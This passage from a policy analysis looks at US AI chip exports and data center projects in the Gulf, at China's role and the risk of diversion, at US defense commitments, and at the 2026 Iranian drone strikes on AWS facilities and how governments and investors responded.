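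The plans look larger when compared with American capacity, but still far from dominant. Data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and Yacoubian and Zabin cite a projection that this share will triple by 2028. If total US consumption is roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, the average data center load was about 20 gigawatts in 2023 and would be about 60 in 2028. The Gulf plans equal about half of the 2023 load and 15 percent of the 2028 load. OpenAI alone has announced two 10-gigawatt projects, one with Nvidia and one with the chip designer Broadcom.

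The Gulf figure could also be too low or too high. In September 2026, the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah gave targets of 5 gigawatts for Abu Dhabi and over 6 for HUMAIN (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*). Together, these exceed Soliman's total even without counting Qatar. But Soliman also cites a forecast that all data centers in the six Gulf monarchies will reach only 3.3 gigawatts by 2030. If the forecast is right, most of the planned capacity will come in the 2030s or not at all.

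A small share could still matter if American companies had nowhere else to build in time. Jesse Marks makes this argument in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 2026). In a Gallup poll he cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Equipment is also short. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid components may lengthen the wait. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned data center projects.

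Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called such worries overblown. They said the problem was largely one of permits, which state and federal regulators could fix. Failing that, they said, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty of energy and were more reliable allies. The polls weaken the first argument, because faster permits do not make voters want a data center nearby. The second argument still holds. The Gulf can offer cheap power, willing governments and speed, but losing it would probably delay American companies and raise their costs rather than cut off their access to compute.

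HUMAIN's October agreement shows how Saudi Arabia and the United States depend on each other. Of its 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer that HUMAIN has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Saudi Arabia could cut off that customer's power, but doing so would put the next chip shipment at risk, because the customer, the chipmaker and the government that licenses the chips are all American.

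Gulf capital gives similarly limited leverage. MGX is backing Stargate, OpenAI's US infrastructure project, and has invested in xAI alongside Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Losing such investors would hurt AI developers that spend far more than they earn. But a fund can withhold only future investment, since its earlier money has already paid for shares and buildings in America.

Hosts also have power over the data centers on their territory. Yacoubian and Zabin point out that even where American companies control the technology, the host government sets the rules for its use, and that Abu Dhabi and Dubai already run AI surveillance across thousands of cameras. A host could also seize the data centers, as oil producers once nationalized foreign companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think pooling seized chips to train one huge model would be difficult, and the host would also lose its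 American support.

### The case against large exports

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the United States would create this dependence for no good reason. Every major AI company is trying to buy every chip it can find, so a chip sold to a Gulf company is one fewer for an American company. In their view, selling only to American companies with data centers in the Gulf would not solve the problem, because each developer would feel pressure to follow its competitors to cheap energy and capital. The industry would move abroad, and the United States would acquire a new dependence on the Gulf after half a century of trying to escape its dependence on Gulf oil.

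They also doubt that the Gulf states have chosen sides. China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. Beijing did not protest when G42 cut its ties with Huawei, and they call this "a revealing silence". They argue that Washington can bargain hard because China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own market, let alone export them at scale.

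They favor limited sales. Their preferred deal would let American companies build some Gulf data centers with local partners but would keep the largest ones in the United States. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In exchange, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

Their companion piece gives numbers for checking the later deals. They consider exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. Selling Gulf companies more than about 400,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, over two years would put those companies on track to build data centers at the frontier of AI. They count one GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 equal nearly 90,000 H100s, well under the threshold. The 100,000 chips a year in earlier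 press reports would have passed it in less than two years. Under the July rule, however, the November limit no longer seems to bind G42 as long as it needs no license.

Supporters of the exports reply that someone else will supply the technology if the United States does not. Soliman argued in *Foreign Policy*, in an essay excerpted by the Middle East Institute, that if the United States turns away willing partners out of suspicion, China will quickly fill the vacuum. Gulf companies are also taking American technology to other regions. Yacoubian and Zabin mention a $1 billion Emirati commitment to AI in Africa and a G42-led deal in Vietnam, at a time when American foreign aid is shrinking. Joshua Yaphe's *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East* is more cautious, pointing out that selling chips and building data centers do not amount to an alliance committed to American systems and standards.

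The scarcity argument is strongest for chips that Gulf companies own and use themselves. It is weaker for data centers that serve American customers, since Americans still get the use of those chips. The headline totals in gigawatts do not show who owns the chips or who uses them.

### Whether China is an alternative

Trump's advisers worried in 2025 that continued refusals would drive the UAE to Huawei, according to the Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*. Huawei had not exported any AI chips at that point. Yacoubian and Zabin note that China does not regulate chip exports tightly, but that is little use to a buyer if the factories cannot meet demand.

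The position may be starting to change. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). But that is one undecided project, about a twentieth the size of AMD's plan with HUMAIN, and it does not show that Huawei could equip a campus of several gigawatts.

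China is much stronger in the other parts of the system. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers or supplied telecom networks in the Gulf for nearly a decade, and much of that equipment is still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Chinese companies also lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Saudi Arabia has turned to one of these companies, MiniMax, for an Arabic AI model, according to a headline carried with Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026).

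American leverage over Gulf governments is limited whether the United States withholds chips or access to its models. Chips are difficult to replace, but withholding them takes years to have its full effect. Access to American models can end in a day, but a Gulf government could then run a Chinese model on the Nvidia chips it already has.

The political scientist Andrew Leber (2025) goes further, writing that, at least for now, no amount of American investment or shared technology would get the Gulf states to turn away from China. G42's break with Huawei shows that a single company can be induced to give up Chinese equipment in exchange for access to chips. But the evidence supports Leber's doubt about whole countries, because the Gulf states have continued to trade with China and use Chinese networks despite the chip deals.

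### Diversion

Those ties are the main reason to fear diversion, whether by smuggling or by remote rental. In May 2025, as Trump announced the Gulf deals, the Commerce Department issued guidance requiring its approval for them. An official told Axios that the aim was to stop adversaries from using workarounds to reach American chips (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025).

The public case that chips could reach China through the Gulf is based more on opportunity than on known incidents. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite trade, military exercises and personal connections between the Gulf and China, but no shipment of chips from one to the other. They name India and Southeast Asia as the hot spots for chip smuggling, and their main concern about the Gulf is investment in Chinese technology. They would require regular reports on where chips are and bar Chinese customers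 from using them to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work. They would let Chinese customers use Gulf cloud services for other purposes, because Washington has some influence over customers who depend on foreign clouds.

American policy toward China has since complicated the argument. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies (Arab News, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). If Chinese companies can buy a chip legally, stopping them from getting it through Abu Dhabi achieves little. Guarding against diversion still makes sense for any chips in the Gulf that are more advanced than those Washington allows China to buy.

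## Whether the protection holds

Between September 2024 and November 2025, Washington made new defense promises to the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia while negotiating with Gulf states over chips. Those promises were tested when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit American data centers in the Gulf.

### What Washington has promised

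President Joe Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner on 23 September 2024, a status that only India shared. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) describes the status as a basis for joint training, exercises and military cooperation. Biden also affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense", but did not promise to fight for the country. The statement covers AI, including Microsoft's investment in G42, in a separate section on trade and technology.

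In May 2025, four days after the United States and the UAE unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, the Pentagon announced plans for a fuller defense partnership. The two countries' defense ministers had signed a letter of intent, according to the National Guard Bureau's *Texas Guard Pairs with United Arab Emirates in State Partnership Program* (2025). The UAE also began a partnership with the Texas National Guard that includes work on air and missile defense.

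Qatar received the most explicit promise. After Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, the United States will treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones "if necessary". CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls this guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country.

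But the president still decides what is necessary, and the order gives Qatar no right that a court could enforce. A later president could easily reverse it, as The Soufan Center's *Saudi De-Facto Leader MBS Visit Cements Strategic Ties to Washington* (2025) points out. The order does not mention AI or data centers, though a large data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure.

Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025, but neither government released the text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists easier access for American defense firms, Saudi money to offset American costs, and Saudi recognition of the United States as its primary strategic partner. The fact sheet contains no American pledge to fight for the kingdom, and it treats the AI memorandum as a separate agreement. The Soufan Center nevertheless describes the deal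 as an American agreement to defend the kingdom.

Trump also designated Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally. That status carries no duty of mutual defense, and the United States can revoke it at any time, according to Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step*. Riyadh had wanted a defense treaty ratified by the Senate. The Biden administration was negotiating one until the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 derailed the talks, political scientist F. Gregory Gause writes in an article for the Middle East Institute.

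Like Truman's letter and the Carter Doctrine, the published promises leave the decision to fight with the president. Their strength also does not match the size of each country's AI plans. Qatar got the firmest promise, though its plans are smaller than the UAE's, and the executive order cites its hosting of American forces and its work as a mediator. Gause argues that real economic interdependence would be a more certain sign of an American commitment than any executive order, and that AI companies could bind the United States and Saudi Arabia together as the American oil companies once did.

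### The attacks on data centers

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a London defense think tank. A third data center, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but accounts differ on how. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, while Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, lists the Bahrain site among three hit by drones or missiles. Amazon's account is probably the most reliable, since the company could inspect the building and had no obvious reason to admit direct hits in the UAE but hide one in Bahrain.

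The outages spread to banking, payments and consumer services. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had followed the standard advice to spread their work across zones could still lose service.

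Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain on 1 April, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April, Amazon said that neither region could support customer applications. Fire suppression systems had added to the damage by flooding some of the equipment, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

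More strikes followed in July. ICT Business, citing a conflict-monitoring group, reports that they occurred at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July. Bahrain's main telecom operator runs a site at Askar that houses AWS equipment. Satellite images showed damage in both towns.

In September, Amazon gave up on restoring its Bahrain facility and one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Some customers lost data permanently, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. But in a notice copied by StatusGator, an outage-tracking service, Amazon said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Copies outside the Gulf protected these customers, which supports Soliman's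 view that the United States need not defend Gulf data centers the way it defended oil.

Iran left little doubt that it saw American technology companies as targets. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The Guards said they had attacked data centers that supported enemy military and intelligence operations.

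Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that the AWS systems serving Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for the US military. But RUSI's researchers think Iran very probably did not know whether the sites had any military use, because cloud companies do not publish where each client's work runs. They suggest that Iran also wanted to frighten investors and disrupt daily life. Both aims would make a commercial data center worth hitting even if it held no military data.

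### How much the air defenses stopped

According to Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war up to 6 May. Of these, 150 missiles and 253 drones got through, so the defenses stopped about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present".

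The same figures are less reassuring for a single site. If each drone independently has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through (253 divided by 5,208), the chance that 20 drones all fail is 0.951^20, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one hit.

| Drones sent at one site | Chance of at least one hit at the average rate | Chance if defenses let half as many through |
|---|---|---|
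| 5 | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 63% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | 71% |

Iran launched an average of more than 70 drones a day over this period, so it could easily have sent 20 at one target. The defenses would have to stop about 99.5 percent of drones to keep the chance that at least one of those 20 gets through down to 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that each drone independently has the average chance of getting through. A large group arriving together could overwhelm the defenses and get through at a higher rate. But commanders can put their best defenses around the most valuable sites, and a drone that gets through may still miss its target. The figures also stop before the July strikes on Bahrain.

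Soliman describes two ways Gulf states could better protect data centers from air attack. They could give each cluster its own air defenses, or rely on national systems that also protect cities and bases. He notes that defending a whole country is typically harder than defending a few sites, and could cost more.

### Whether alignment drew the attacks

Farsakh asks whether alignment with Washington was "the cause of the threat, rather than the cure for it". The United States started this war together with Israel, and he says it did not meaningfully consult the Gulf governments that then came under fire. The old formula assumes that the danger comes from somebody other than the protector. Because the United States was already fighting Iran in 2026, the war also cannot show whether it would have fought solely to defend a Gulf state, a question the 2019 attack left open.

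As evidence, Farsakh compares Gulf states. The UAE had the closest ties to both Israel and the United States, and he says Iran targeted it more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance. But their distance did not spare them. Iranian strikes stopped liquefied natural gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, and Qatari sites were on the list of 29 targets. Farsakh also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by as much as 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia. Moreover, the comparison cannot separate the effect of American ties from that of Israeli ones.

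His argument is more convincing when applied only to data centers. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies are also in the region, but the companies reported to be on Iran's list are American. When Gulf governments replaced Chinese technology with American technology to get chips, they probably made their computing a more attractive target for Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues more harshly that Washington turned data centers into a "loyalty test" and then put them to military use.

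Soliman replies that the reasons for building AI in the Gulf have not changed. State funds there can still spend $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt of computing, and energy is still cheap. The Gulf is also close to its customers. A data round trip between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. He concedes that wider attacks on power plants would undermine the case for cheap energy. His argument explains why construction might continue, but a state can keep building under attack whether or not anyone protects it. Farsakh also expects Gulf technology investment to continue, so they disagree mainly over how closely Gulf governments will tie themselves to Washington.

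One writer in Arab News has declared the old bargain dead. The law firm Steptoe takes a milder view, that Gulf states are hedging more and the United States has a smaller role as guarantor. However, Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026) cites the nuclear cooperation agreement the two countries signed in the summer of 2026. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, said in May that his country was not hedging on American technology but "doubling down on it".

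These choices suggest that Gulf governments see no substitute for the United States, at least in advanced technology and arms, but that does not make it a reliable partner. One day after the nuclear agreement, Trump tried to link its approval to Saudi Arabia opening formal relations with Israel, which the Saudi government refuses to do without progress toward a Palestinian state.

### What investors and governments have done since

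The UAE has kept building but is changing the design. In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the war had prompted a rethink of the 5-gigawatt project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus, as Stan (2026) explains in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. A week earlier, the developer, Khazna, had said the first 200 megawatts were on track for the last quarter of the year. The two reports are consistent if the redesign mainly affects later phases.

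Splitting the campus into five sites would not stop more drones. If Iran divided 20 drones equally among the sites, it could still expect about one hit in total, but each site would have an 18 percent chance of being hit, compared with 63 percent for the undivided campus. If Iran sent all 20 at one site, the other four would keep running.

Experts disagree on how much hardening data centers would help. An executive at Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that security features would raise the cost of a data center by 5 to 7 percent. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA thinks little can harden these buildings against bombs and drones, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Insurance costs are rising fast, and some insurers won't cover certain risks.

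Gulf investors have not pulled back. MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund in July, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. An adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that among other foreign investors, some were going ahead almost as before, while others preferred to wait.

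American cloud companies are still expanding in Saudi Arabia. Around the start of September, Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts there by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi data centers would open to customers in November. Yet in mid-September Amazon was telling customers to move out of its damaged regions in Bahrain and the UAE, with no date for full recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

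OpenAI has been more cautious about the Abu Dhabi campus. It was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had signed no lease by mid-September, sixteen months after the announcement. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). The company clearly still wants Gulf customers and capital, but it doesn't have to put its most important computing within range of Iranian drones to get them. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies.

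Washington's clearest response for the UAE was the July chip rule, which gave the country easier access to the technology Iran had been attacking, as a reward for its help in the war. Soliman had called for defense arrangements that give computing the same priority as energy facilities. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor any Gulf state appeared to have announced such an arrangement.
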